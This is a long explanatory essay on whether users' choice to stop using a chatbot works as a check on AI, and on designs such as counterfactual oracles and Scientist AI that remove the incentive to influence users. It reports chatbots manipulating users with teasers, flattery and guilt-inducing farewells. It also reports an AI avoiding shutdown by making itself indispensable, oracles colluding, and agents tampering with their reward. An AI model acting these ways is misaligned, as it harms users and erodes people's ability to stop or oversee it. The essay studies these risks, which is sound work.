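Philosophers have mostly studied the related question of what makes an influence manipulative. Robert Noggle surveys their answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Their work suggests several tests, but a failed check differs from manipulation, which usually wrongs somebody. The check fails when people keep using the system although they ought to stop, and that can happen without anyone wronging them.

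### How much influence would it take?

Suppose a woman ought to stop using a chatbot because its advice about her medicines is bad. After each call, she has a 30% chance of stopping for good, so the chance that she makes ten more calls is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the chatbot's answers cut her chance of stopping after each call to 5%, the chance of ten more calls is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The 30% and 5% figures are invented, as are the other chances of stopping in the table.

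| Chance of stopping after each call | Chance of at least ten more calls | Average number of further calls |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 2.3 |
| 27% | 4% | 2.7 |
| 15% | 20% | 5.7 |
| 5% | 60% | 19 |

A weak influence, such as one that lowers her chance of stopping from 30% to 27%, leaves the check almost as good as before. A strong influence would be hard to spot by watching her, because she would make the next call seven times out of ten even without it, so most of her calls would look the same.

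The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to stop, which can make the result misleading. Suppose half of the people who ought to stop have a 55% chance of stopping after each call, and the other half have a 5% chance. The average chance is still 30%. But about 30% of the whole group will make ten more calls, nearly all of them from the second half, while a company that knew only the average would expect about 3%.

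### Does the decision still respond to reasons?

Users' decisions to stop work as a check only if they stop more often when they have good reason to. A high rate of stopping isn't enough if people stop at random. Suppose users of a plain chatbot stop after 30% of calls when its advice is harming them and after 5% when it is helping. If a flattering version lowers the 30% to 5%, users stop equally often in both cases, so whether they stop no longer depends on whether the advice is good.

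This reasons test resembles a family of views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Moti Gorin thinks manipulative influence deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo adds that a manipulator uses a person's reasoning rather than switching it off, so that the person fails to do what they have reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. That fits chatbots well, since a person who decides to ask another question is usually thinking clearly about something.

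The standard objection is that reasons come in many kinds. Someone talking to a companion chatbot at two in the morning has a reason to continue, because she enjoys it, and a reason to stop, because she starts work at eight. An experimenter has to decide which reason counts before measuring whether she responds to it.

A chatbot can also undermine the check by giving a user false beliefs. If it has convinced her that pharmacists usually get dosages wrong, asking the chatbot instead is reasonable given what she believes, but her beliefs no longer depend on the facts. Researchers therefore need to test whether she stops asking when the advice is actually bad. They can do this for questions with right and wrong answers, but it is much harder for advice about whether to leave a husband.

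### Would the person endorse the influence?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. It distinguishes this from persuasion, which openly offers someone reasons or incentives, and coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. In both of those cases, she knows what is happening and could later explain why she acted. Manipulation steers her without her knowing, so she can't endorse the decision as her own.

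Their example is a lover of martinis who shouldn't drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him and he gives in, they haven't manipulated him, because he knew what they were doing and could weigh it. If other friends secretly arrange for him to see articles about alcohol and weight gain, and he stays sober, they have manipulated him, even though he made the better choice. By the same reasoning, someone can be manipulated into a call she would have made anyway.

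It isn't obvious how much a person must understand before an influence stops being hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people can manage with reliable assumptions, and that smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to add the warnings so that smokers would switch to drinking.

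That reply helps with chatbots. Users don't need to know how a reward model works, but most of them probably assume that an answer contains the best the chatbot has to offer. An answer that holds back the best part makes that assumption false.

An influence can lead people to endorse it, and this weakness in the endorsement test matters more here than in ethics. In the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, people who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. The test is about what they would say if they understood the influence, so their ratings don't settle it, and nobody can apply the test just by asking users whether they are happy.

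People can also endorse an influence that they can't resist. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is common in human life and often harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Someone who pays for a jealous companion character may know why it sulks when she leaves, and enjoy the sulking. The influence then passes the endorsement test, but she may still be unable to end the conversation and go to bed.

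### Does the influence exploit a weakness?

Defining bad influence as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning makes the category either too narrow or too broad. Read literally, the definition covers little except an imaginary kind of subliminal advertising that works, but extending it to any influence that isn't an argument covers far too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which gives the employer almost no information about how the applicant normally looks but hardly seems manipulative.

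A more workable test is whether an influence exploits a known weak point, such as curiosity, guilt or the wish to reach a round number. An outsider can often judge this from the message alone. Susser and colleagues recommend looking at practices this way because it is hard to establish what went on in one person's head. They look for hidden influences that exploit vulnerabilities, and they worry more when the influence targets an individual.

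Susser and colleagues discuss a case that is close to a chatbot's farewell. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the company sometimes used its app to ask whether they were sure, tell them that demand was high and urge them, "Make more money, don't stop now!" It also told drivers when they were a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings total. Susser and colleagues conclude that this isn't manipulative, because it is neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the totals to a driver's unpaid bills.

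Other philosophers would disagree, because people ordinarily call nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail manipulation, even though the victim usually notices them. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as a form of manipulation. On that view, a chatbot that makes someone feel guilty about leaving manipulates her openly. The dispute makes little difference to whether initiation works as a check, since a driver who sees exactly what a notification is for may still drive for another hour.

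Intention also matters more to philosophers' accounts of manipulation than to whether initiation works as a check. Susser and colleagues count a hidden influence as manipulation only if someone meant to hide it. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out many versions of an app and keeps those that hold people's attention. The resulting app could have features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

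Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence by someone who doesn't care whether it gives the other person reasons. This definition would cover a company that releases whichever chatbot retained the most users without finding out why they stayed. But the user is no better protected if the company turns out to be innocent, because the influence can stop initiation from working as a check whether or not anyone is to blame.

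### Can the person still stop at a reasonable cost?

*Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of when people control an AI system, calls a person vigilant if she asks for a shutdown whenever letting the system continue would do more harm than good on average. According to the paper, a system that keeps her vigilant and obeys her can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

In an invented example, a shopkeeper uses an assistant for her accounts. Counting its benefits and the chance of a serious error, another year with it is worth −3 to her. Going back to her old bookkeeper is worth 0, so she stops using the assistant. But if she has let the bookkeeper go and keeps her records in a form that only the assistant can use, stopping is worth −10. She is just as vigilant as before, but she correctly decides to keep using the assistant, even though it is harming her, because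 stopping would now be worse.

The cost test detects this case, where the problem is that her reasons have changed. The other tests can miss it because nobody has deceived her and her decision responds to her reasons.

How much someone can reasonably be expected to lose by stopping varies from person to person, as it does with threats. Losing a job is much worse for someone with no other prospects. Having a lot to lose can also be a sign of something good. A blind person who relies on an app to read her post would lose a lot by giving it up, but it would be perverse to make the app worse so that she could leave more easily. A second app that does the same job would help her more. Making it easy to stop also doesn't guarantee that people will, since closing a chat takes almost no effort and people still don't do it.

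### Four outputs compared

The tests give different results for some of the outputs already described.

| Output | Does the decision respond to reasons? | Would she endorse it? | Does it exploit a weakness? | Can she stop cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful suggestion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Teaser | Poorly | Probably not | Yes, curiosity | Yes |
| Guilt-inducing farewell | Usually, after a delay | Mostly not | Yes, but openly | Usually |
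| Unread pasted prompt | No, for the unread part | Depends on the text | Only inattention | Yes |

A useful suggestion might be a button reading "When should I see a doctor?" under an answer about headaches. The button makes another query more likely, but mainly from people who have a reason to want that question answered.

When a chatbot ends an answer with a teaser like those that ChatGPT users complained about in March 2026, the user can't judge whether another call is worthwhile, because the chatbot has withheld the information she would need. She will ask about the mysterious haircut mistake regardless of whether it is serious, trivial or made up. One wasted call matters little, but the problem grows if every answer ends with a teaser, because she never reaches a natural place to stop.

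Guilt-inducing farewells seem worse than teasers but probably weaken the check less in most cases. In the farewell study, most people who replied repeated that they were leaving. The exceptions are people who care about the character, like the woman for whom stopping was no longer easy because her chatbot said it would kill itself if she left.

Initiation can also stop working as a check when a user pastes in the same prompt each time without rereading it. Suppose a woman pastes her headache diary into a chatbot every morning, and its last line asks for one more possible trigger. Nobody has tricked or pressured her. She could easily delete the line, and she might approve of it if she reread it. But because she doesn't reread it, nobody is deciding whether the chatbot should keep suggesting triggers, so there is no check on that part of the call even though she starts each one.

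The reasons test is the most useful of the four for judging whether initiation still works as a check, but it needs the cost test too. The endorsement and exploited-weakness tests matter more for deciding whether a company has treated its users badly. None of the four draws a sharp line. If 3% of the people who ought to stop using a system make ten more calls, that is tolerable when the system gives bad film recommendations but alarming when it gives bad advice about insulin.

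### When many users fail to stop together

The users of a popular chatbot all talk to the same model, so a style that keeps one of them from stopping may work on many others. A million users may therefore not provide a million separate judgments about whether there is a problem.

Suppose that one in ten versions of a chatbot has a style that cuts the user's chance of stopping at each call from 30% to 5%, and that a million people ought to stop. If each person had a separately trained chatbot, about 85,000 of them would make ten more calls, and that total would hardly vary. If they all used the same version, the total would be about 28,000 nine times out of ten and about 600,000 the tenth time. The average is the same in both cases, but sharing a version occasionally leads to a failure seven times larger than the average.

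Large failures are also harder to recover from. A user who misses a problem can normally count on a friend or colleague to point it out, but in a large failure many of those people are getting the same kind of answer from the same chatbot.

Faults that many users share are easy to notice. Users noticed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update immediately because so many of them got it at the same time. Personalisation could make such faults harder to notice. Susser and colleagues stress that digital platforms, unlike billboards, can adapt to each person's vulnerabilities. A model might keep one user coming back with praise, another with worry and a third with gossip. Their complaints would then look unrelated, although the same training had produced all three behaviours.

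### Can an honest tool weaken the check?

The older arguments against relying on tool AI are mostly about what a very capable system might do, but several also apply to a user's decision to use a system again.

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. This is reasonable, because a long run of good answers is evidence that the next one will be good too, and checking takes time. But it also means good answers gradually weaken the check. If an update makes the answers worse, the people who have relied on the tool longest may be the last to notice.

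Branwen also disputes Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps. He assumes that Google constantly runs A/B tests on it to increase its use. Seen from outside, the company, its tests and its software together behave like an agent that tries to get more user traffic. Branwen calls Google Maps a possible "secret agent" for this reason.

This is a stretch as an argument about motives, and choosing between versions is a much weaker force than training. The essay's example from YouTube is stronger. When YouTube began training its recommender to account for the later effects of its recommendations, the lead researcher said the system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar videos. The change produced YouTube's largest single-launch improvement in two years.

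Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, objected that "just make suggestions" is much harder to specify than it sounds. A tool has to choose what to show people. If it chooses by predicting what they will believe or do after reading each possible answer, it is optimising their reactions, even though it only displays text.

Scoring the answers for accuracy doesn't remove the problem. A patient who reads that her illness is hopeless might give up treatment and so make the prediction come true. Scoring the answers by how pleased people are with the outcome is no better, because a false answer might please people more than a true one. Yudkowsky didn't say that any particular failure was certain, and he allowed that a system of this kind might be the right approach.

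Most chatbots don't simulate their users in this way, though Chai came close by selecting replies likely to keep people chatting. Yudkowsky's other point already applies more widely. If someone asks a chess computer why a move is best, the true answer is a search through billions of positions. A person who can't follow that explanation has to use the tool's track record and manner to decide whether to trust it, and it is easy to improve a tool's manner without improving anything else about it.

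*Tools want to become agents* describes how initiation can stop working as a check without the AI tricking the user. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a capable AI for the best plan to run her shop within her budget. The most effective resource she has may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it order the stock and answer the customers. She understands the advice, endorses it and is right to take it. The AI then acts all day without her starting anything.

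*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are building such agents because their users want them. It also argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, so developers can't simply choose docile tools. The popularity of agents in 2026 supports the claim about demand. Branwen gives another reason to expect this demand. As the machine gets faster, the person becomes the slowest part of the process, and competitors who remove that person gain an advantage.

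Whether influence counts as persuasion or manipulation doesn't determine whether the check still works. Honest persuasion can lead people to give up the check, and a clumsy attempt at manipulation may only annoy them into leaving.

### How well does the check survive?

The measured effects are modest, which supports the case for human initiation as a check. Suggested conversation starters barely changed how many days people used a chatbot, the most effective farewell tactic delayed people only briefly, and Sharma and colleagues found that severe potential for disempowerment was rare. None of the measured effects is close to a fall in the chance of stopping from 30% to 5%, and being able to close the app is probably still an effective check for most people using today's chatbots.

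This reply is weaker for the minority who find it hardest to stop, because such a small group barely affects an average. It also gives little evidence about later systems. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with the potential for disempowerment had become more common over time. Most of these studies also measured how much people used a product, not whether they stopped when they should have. A chatbot could leave total use unchanged while keeping more of the people it was harming and losing more of the people it was helping.

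Users also resist by ignoring suggestions, arguing with clingy characters and posting mocking collections of teasers, and companies sometimes respond. This protects people well against influence that is crude enough to notice, but less against a subtler hook like "one more thing". Complaints also don't always favour stopping. In the largest user protest described so far, users demanded that OpenAI bring a model back.

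Finally, people other than the user can step in. A relative can take away a phone, a doctor can contradict the chatbot, and the company can withdraw the model, as OpenAI has done more than once. These protections may prevent more harm than users' own decisions do, and a defender of user initiation as a check can reasonably say that it doesn't have to prevent all harm by itself.

If relatives and companies are what keep people safe, then human initiation is not providing the protection. Initiation was appealing as a check because people could simply stop asking. A relative, by contrast, has to find out what is going on, and a company has to notice the fault and be willing to lose the visits it caused.

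## Can a system be built with no reason to influence the next call?

Users don't always resist a chatbot's influence, and companies may profit from it. Some researchers have therefore tried to design AI systems that gain nothing by influencing people. Several had in mind future systems that could trick people into giving them power, but their designs could also apply to a chatbot that earns more reward when its user calls again.

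Even if a system has no incentive to influence the next call, its outputs can still do so. Similarly, people cancel picnics because of a weather forecast, even though the forecaster gains nothing when they do.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs for a question-answering oracle. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. If people always switched it off before reading its answer, it would gain nothing from manipulating them, but it would also have no reason to answer well.

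Their "counterfactual oracle" does have a reason to answer well:

1. Someone asks a question with a measurable answer, such as how much profit a company will make.
2. The oracle gives its forecast.
3. Usually, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast.
4. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the forecast from everyone. This is called an erasure. A machine waits for the real profit figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

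The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where o is the forecast, F is the actual profit, and I is 1 if the forecast is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², whose average is highest when o equals the average value of F. Since only erased forecasts are scored, the best forecast is the profit to expect if nobody reads it.

Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if the oracle published no forecast. Publishing one affects investors and customers, so the actual profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast.

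| Oracle | Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on what happens after people read the forecast | 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Counterfactual | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |

An ordinary oracle that forecast 6 would be wrong, because the profit would be 7.8. It does best by forecasting 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast is accurate, but it creates 4.5 of the profit. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to inflate its forecast this way.

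Armstrong and O'Rourke used the same rule in an experiment with 26 invented companies and a small neural network. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for published ones. This is the intended result, but the test was very small and the network had no means of manipulating anyone.

The design is especially useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-negating prophecies, meaning predictions that prevent what they predict. If an oracle warns that a dam will fail and engineers repair it, an ordinary scoring system would mark the warning as wrong, but a counterfactual oracle would not be penalized. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning.

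### What the counterfactual oracle costs

In the example, the published forecast is 1.8 too low because it predicts what would happen if nobody read it. The questions must also have answers that a machine can score after an erasure. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets feedback about once every 100 questions.

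*Contest*, an online call for questions to put to such oracles, adds that users can't have long discussions with them to clarify terms. That rules out much of what people do with chatbots. A machine also can't work out whether advice about a family argument would have helped someone who never saw the advice.

The design depends most on the oracle being unable to influence its reward when its forecast is erased. It fails if the oracle can manipulate the machine that scores it. It can also fail if someone responds to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle's best forecast then has to account for the effect of the second's published forecast, so erasing the first forecast no longer keeps the outcome free of an oracle's influence.

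*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that a trained model may take the effects of its answers into account even if its reward ignores them. The model's behaviour depends on how it represents the imaginary case in which nobody reads the answer, and the post says researchers don't know how to train a model to ignore all its effects. It still describes counterfactual oracles as potentially much safer than ordinary ones.

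Within these limits, the design removes the incentive to get people to use the system again, because the oracle gets no reward when someone who could return reads its answer.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle" chooses from a list of answers that people believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. People read the answer, see what happens and reward the oracle. This lets them ask less precise questions. A funder could ask which research project is most promising, pay for that project and a randomly chosen one, and base the reward on how much better the recommended project turned out.

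The oracle can still earn reward from a self-fulfilling prediction, because people read its answer before it is rewarded. For example, it might be asked which of two shares will rise more in a week.

| Share | Rise if the oracle doesn't name it | Rise if the oracle names it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 6% |
| B | 3% | 9% |

Suppose an oracle is asked which of two shares will rise more, and whichever share it names will then rise more. Either answer would be correct, so the oracle's answer determines the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

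The design depends most on the assumption that the list contains nothing harmful, even when messages are combined. If messages of up to five bits are safe, an oracle can safely choose among 32 messages. Two oracles that each supply half of a ten-bit answer can produce 1,024 messages, some of which may be dangerous. If people can judge only the combined answer, both oracles could get more reward by cooperating on a harmful one. For the same reason, an oracle's reward must depend on only one answer at a time. The paper reports no experiment with this design.

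Limiting a chatbot to a short list of possible outputs would prevent it from inventing a new teaser, but it wouldn't necessarily make the product less habit-forming. People could still open a horoscope app every morning even if it had only 50 prewritten messages.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI that can hold a whole conversation. Its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, replies and gives rewards. The AI chooses its messages only to earn reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode and sets its remaining rewards to zero.

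The AI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the rewards are final. So a plan to gain money or power outside can't increase the AI's rewards. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the AI gains nothing from that episode either.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the AI would eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor it learns from. Proving that it would still have no reason to influence the outside world is harder, because the AI has to learn that outside events can't affect its reward. It might instead model its reward as the number stored in the computer's memory, which the operator could change after leaving the room. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, that model fits the AI's experience as well as the correct one.

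To favour the correct theory, the researchers penalise theories that use more memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that modelling both the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. They found that memory use rose with the size of the environment among AI agents scoring above the median on a public leaderboard. This finding is only loosely related to the assumption, and a compact theory that includes the outside world would violate the assumption.

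Even if the assumption holds, the proof covers only what happens eventually. The researchers offer informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then. Nobody can test the full design, since the AI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

The sealed room also gives little protection against flattery. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the AI is rewarded for convincing answers, and for correct ones only insofar as the operator can recognise them. If the operator likes praise, giving it raises the AI's reward in the current call. It may also make the operator more likely to return, although the AI has no incentive to cause this.

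### Leaving the user's preferences out of the score

Chatbots and recommenders can't be kept in a sealed room, because people use them in daily life. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead change how a system scores its actions. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it on purpose. The system's score excludes any benefit that comes from changing the delicate part.

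To do this, designers first estimate how the person's preferences would develop if the system followed some default behaviour. They then score each possible action as if the preferences would develop that way whatever the system did. The invented figures below show the average number of further questions after two answers about a headache.

| Answer | Questions from existing interests | Questions from a new fear of tumours | Ordinary score | Score without changed preferences |
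|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Alarming | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

A system rewarded for further questions would normally choose the alarming answer. With the changed score, it chooses the plain one.

The system doesn't act to keep preferences fixed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, but someone is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long way round and earns 1 point. This agent doesn't use the person as a means of reaching the ice cream, but it does take the short path if the person falls in by accident.

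The approach makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning the system is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they are influenced by many sources. But they also consider a user who happens to find radicalising articles the most interesting. A recommender designed only to interest this user would still do harm.

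The researchers tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had used to study context swapping. The new score slowed the drift in users' preferences and had little effect on accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences a little. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same favourite topics, so it changes their preferences whether or not its score rewards the change.

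In the test, Farquhar and colleagues deliberately let the recommender influence loyalty, which determined how often users came back. They treated loyalty as something the recommender could fairly build through good service. The new score therefore made no appreciable difference to how loyalty changed. To protect the decision to call again, a designer would have to treat loyalty as delicate too. The system would then get no credit for return visits, including those it had earned by being useful.

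Measurement is also a problem with real people. The designers need to know which effects on a person's behaviour pass through her preferences, and the researchers show that experiments alone generally can't establish this over several steps. In a simulation, the designers can look this up.

### Penalising the change itself

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to limit a recommender's influence on people's preferences as well as its incentive to influence them. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, then use it to predict how a new recommender would change those preferences. A recommender loses points if people like its choices only because it has changed their tastes.

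This requires a standard for acceptable change. Carroll and colleagues use two. The first is how much people would have valued the recommended items under their original preferences. The second is how much they would have valued them under "natural" preferences, those they would have developed with a random feed. The penalised recommender optimises for both standards and for ordinary engagement.

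The table shows total scores for simulated users. The recommenders in the first two rows had no penalty.

| Recommender trained for | Engagement | Value under original preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users toward one set of preferences that made them easier to predict. The short-sighted one did the same, but less strongly, so removing the reason to plan ahead didn't remove the influence. The penalty worked much better, but it lowered engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Few companies would consider that loss slight, as Carroll and colleagues do.

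The researchers also chose a simulation in which a recommender would gain by manipulating people, which may not always be possible in real settings. They knew the simulated users perfectly, whereas a company would have to rely on a predictive model. When they used such a model to train an unpenalised recommender, the model estimated its combined score at 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. The model still ranked it below the penalised version, but a company that looked only at the score would have thought it much safer than it was.

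The method works only if its standard for acceptable change is sound. A random feed may not show how people would develop naturally, and a chatbot has no obvious equivalent, since random replies would be nonsense. The penalty can also discourage good changes. If a recommender introduces someone to cooking and she comes to love it, her new interest counts against the recommender.

### Scientist AI

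The most ambitious proposal is to build a powerful AI that has no goals in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

Several features are meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. Training uses a fixed set of data, so nothing that happens after an answer affects the score. Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. It also keeps no memory between questions. It treats most writing as evidence that someone made a claim, not as an example to imitate, so it could learn that people flatter each other without learning to flatter.

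When predictions are self-fulfilling, there may be more than one correct answer. Suppose a bank is sound but would collapse if enough customers withdrew their money. If the AI publishes a 5% chance of failure, customers stay calm and the forecast is accurate. A forecast of 90% would also be accurate, because publishing it would cause a panic that raised the chance of failure to 90%.

The 2025 paper's solution resembles the counterfactual oracle. Users can ask what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. A second copy of the AI can then judge whether revealing the answer would cause harm. But if the imaginary situation contradicts the AI's data, the question has no defined answer. Any number would then satisfy the training objective, so the AI would regain the freedom the design was meant to remove.

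In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the AI can predict, whether the figure is 5%, 90% or any other. A separate program then chooses among the forecasts that would prove accurate, using written criteria, such as safety, that people can inspect. For the bank, it would presumably publish 5%. Publishing the forecast still influences customers, but people can see how the program chose it and object to the choice.

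The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. It puts an upper limit on the probability:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If one in a million predictors were dangerous and training made them at most 100 times as common, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. These figures are invented, and the paper doesn't measure R or C.

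The result therefore depends on C and R both being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects. The argument could fail if some ordinary feature that improves accuracy also made predictors dangerous. They also concede that a model's internal workings might contain beliefs that it can't express in words, so its stated reasons might be incomplete.

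Neither paper presents a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper specifies what the step separating claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished method for it. *AI Safety* (2026) supports the approach but says it should work alongside independent checks and operational controls on the whole system.

Even a perfect version could be habit-forming. Suppose the woman with the headache asks it for the probability that she has a brain tumour, and it gives a tiny figure. She adds that she slept badly and the figure changes slightly, so she adds what she ate. By midnight she has asked 40 times. Every answer was honest, and none was chosen to make her ask again. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee isn't meant for this case, because it concerns harms that require a predictor to be wrong in a coordinated way.

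### The makers can still choose

A company can also bring the incentive back by choosing among finished systems based on how many users return. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a chatbot by a method that never rewards return visits. By chance, the share of users who come back differs slightly between versions, averaging 40% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 20 will typically bring back about 42%. If the company makes 20 variants of the winner by the same method, picks the best again and continues for five rounds in all, the figure will reach about 49%, provided that each set of variants differs as much as the first and the tests are exact.

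The rules for training Scientist AI forbid developers from choosing among predictors based on what happened after release, even to find the most accurate one. But an outsider couldn't confirm that the company had followed this rule just by questioning the finished predictor, because the rule concerns the company's behavior.

A company could also keep the rule and build a different kind of product around the predictor. The 2025 paper warns that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and then doing it. A chatbot company would only need to ask how likely each draft reply was to bring the user back tomorrow. It could then use the answers to choose among drafts, as Chai did in 2023, but with a much better predictor.

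Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that blocks any action whose predicted risk of harm is too high. It might block a reply likely to drive a user to suicide, but it would probably allow one that keeps the user talking for another ten minutes, unless someone had listed that as a harm.

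## What do AI companies do to limit engagement-seeking behaviour?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents describing how their models should behave, including how to treat people who might come to depend on them. OpenAI has also added controls to ChatGPT, such as a reminder to take a break. The companies have published much less about whether these guidelines and controls change how people use their products.

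### What the written rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, ranks its instructions by authority. Neither users nor the developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can override a root rule. Guidelines, on matters such as style, give way whenever a user asks for something different. Three of the document's rules bear on engagement:

- "No other objectives", a root rule, forbids a model to pursue goals of its own, including revenue for OpenAI.
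- "Respect real-world ties", also a root rule, forbids any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions".
- "Don't have an agenda" forbids a model to steer users toward ends of its own, for example by manipulating them or concealing relevant facts.

The document illustrates its rules with good and bad replies. When a user mentions feeling lonely tonight, the assistant offers to talk in the good reply, while in the bad one it says that it wishes it could hold the user and that their conversations make it "so happy". Because the rule on real-world ties is a root rule, it should also apply to a companion app that another company builds on OpenAI's models, regardless of that company's instructions.

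The rules less clearly forbid teasers. A teaser conceals a relevant fact, but the third rule is about concealment that serves the model's own agenda, and a model that picked up the habit during training may not have one.

The document allows closing offers, since some of its examples of good replies end with one. In one example, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, and the model sets out both sides and then asks, "Would you like more information on either?"

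OpenAI has updated the document several times since. In December 2025, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults when serious risks arise. In August 2026, it clarified how the model should relate to teenagers.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's model Claude not to flatter people or pursue engagement or reliance for its own sake. Askell and colleagues say the document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic's summary adds that Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

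These aims can conflict. If an adult wants to talk until three in the morning, a chatbot that urges them to go to bed is second-guessing their decision, but one that keeps talking may be reinforcing a habit they regret.

OpenAI's rules contain a similar conflict. When a user asks whether to break up with someone, the model is supposed to help them think and not decide for them. In the rules' example of a good reply, the model asks what felt different when things began to change. This question leaves the decision to the user, but it also gives them a reason to send another message.

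### Rules for the model and choices by the company

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a more direct promise. It says the "No other objectives" section commits the company to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The October text of that section mentions revenue but not time, so OpenAI seems to have added the commitment on time later.

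The promise depends on how OpenAI decides whether time spent is beneficial. If it treats every return visit as a sign of usefulness, visits caused by a teaser would count as beneficial too. The promise also concerns optimising responses, and it isn't clear whether that includes choosing between finished versions of a model. Return visits seem to have counted in favour of the flattering GPT-4o update at that stage.

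The same post calls the Model Spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of how the models behave. It also says that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product. ChatGPT's model could therefore follow every rule in the Spec while the interface added suggested questions or notifications.

Along with the post, OpenAI released tests that cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples of each. Newer models comply with the document more often than older ones. OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to having judged older models by rules written after their release.

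OpenAI tests separately for emotional reliance. According to Search Engine Journal, the company uses this term when someone shows signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that the company will now run these tests as a standard step before releasing future models.

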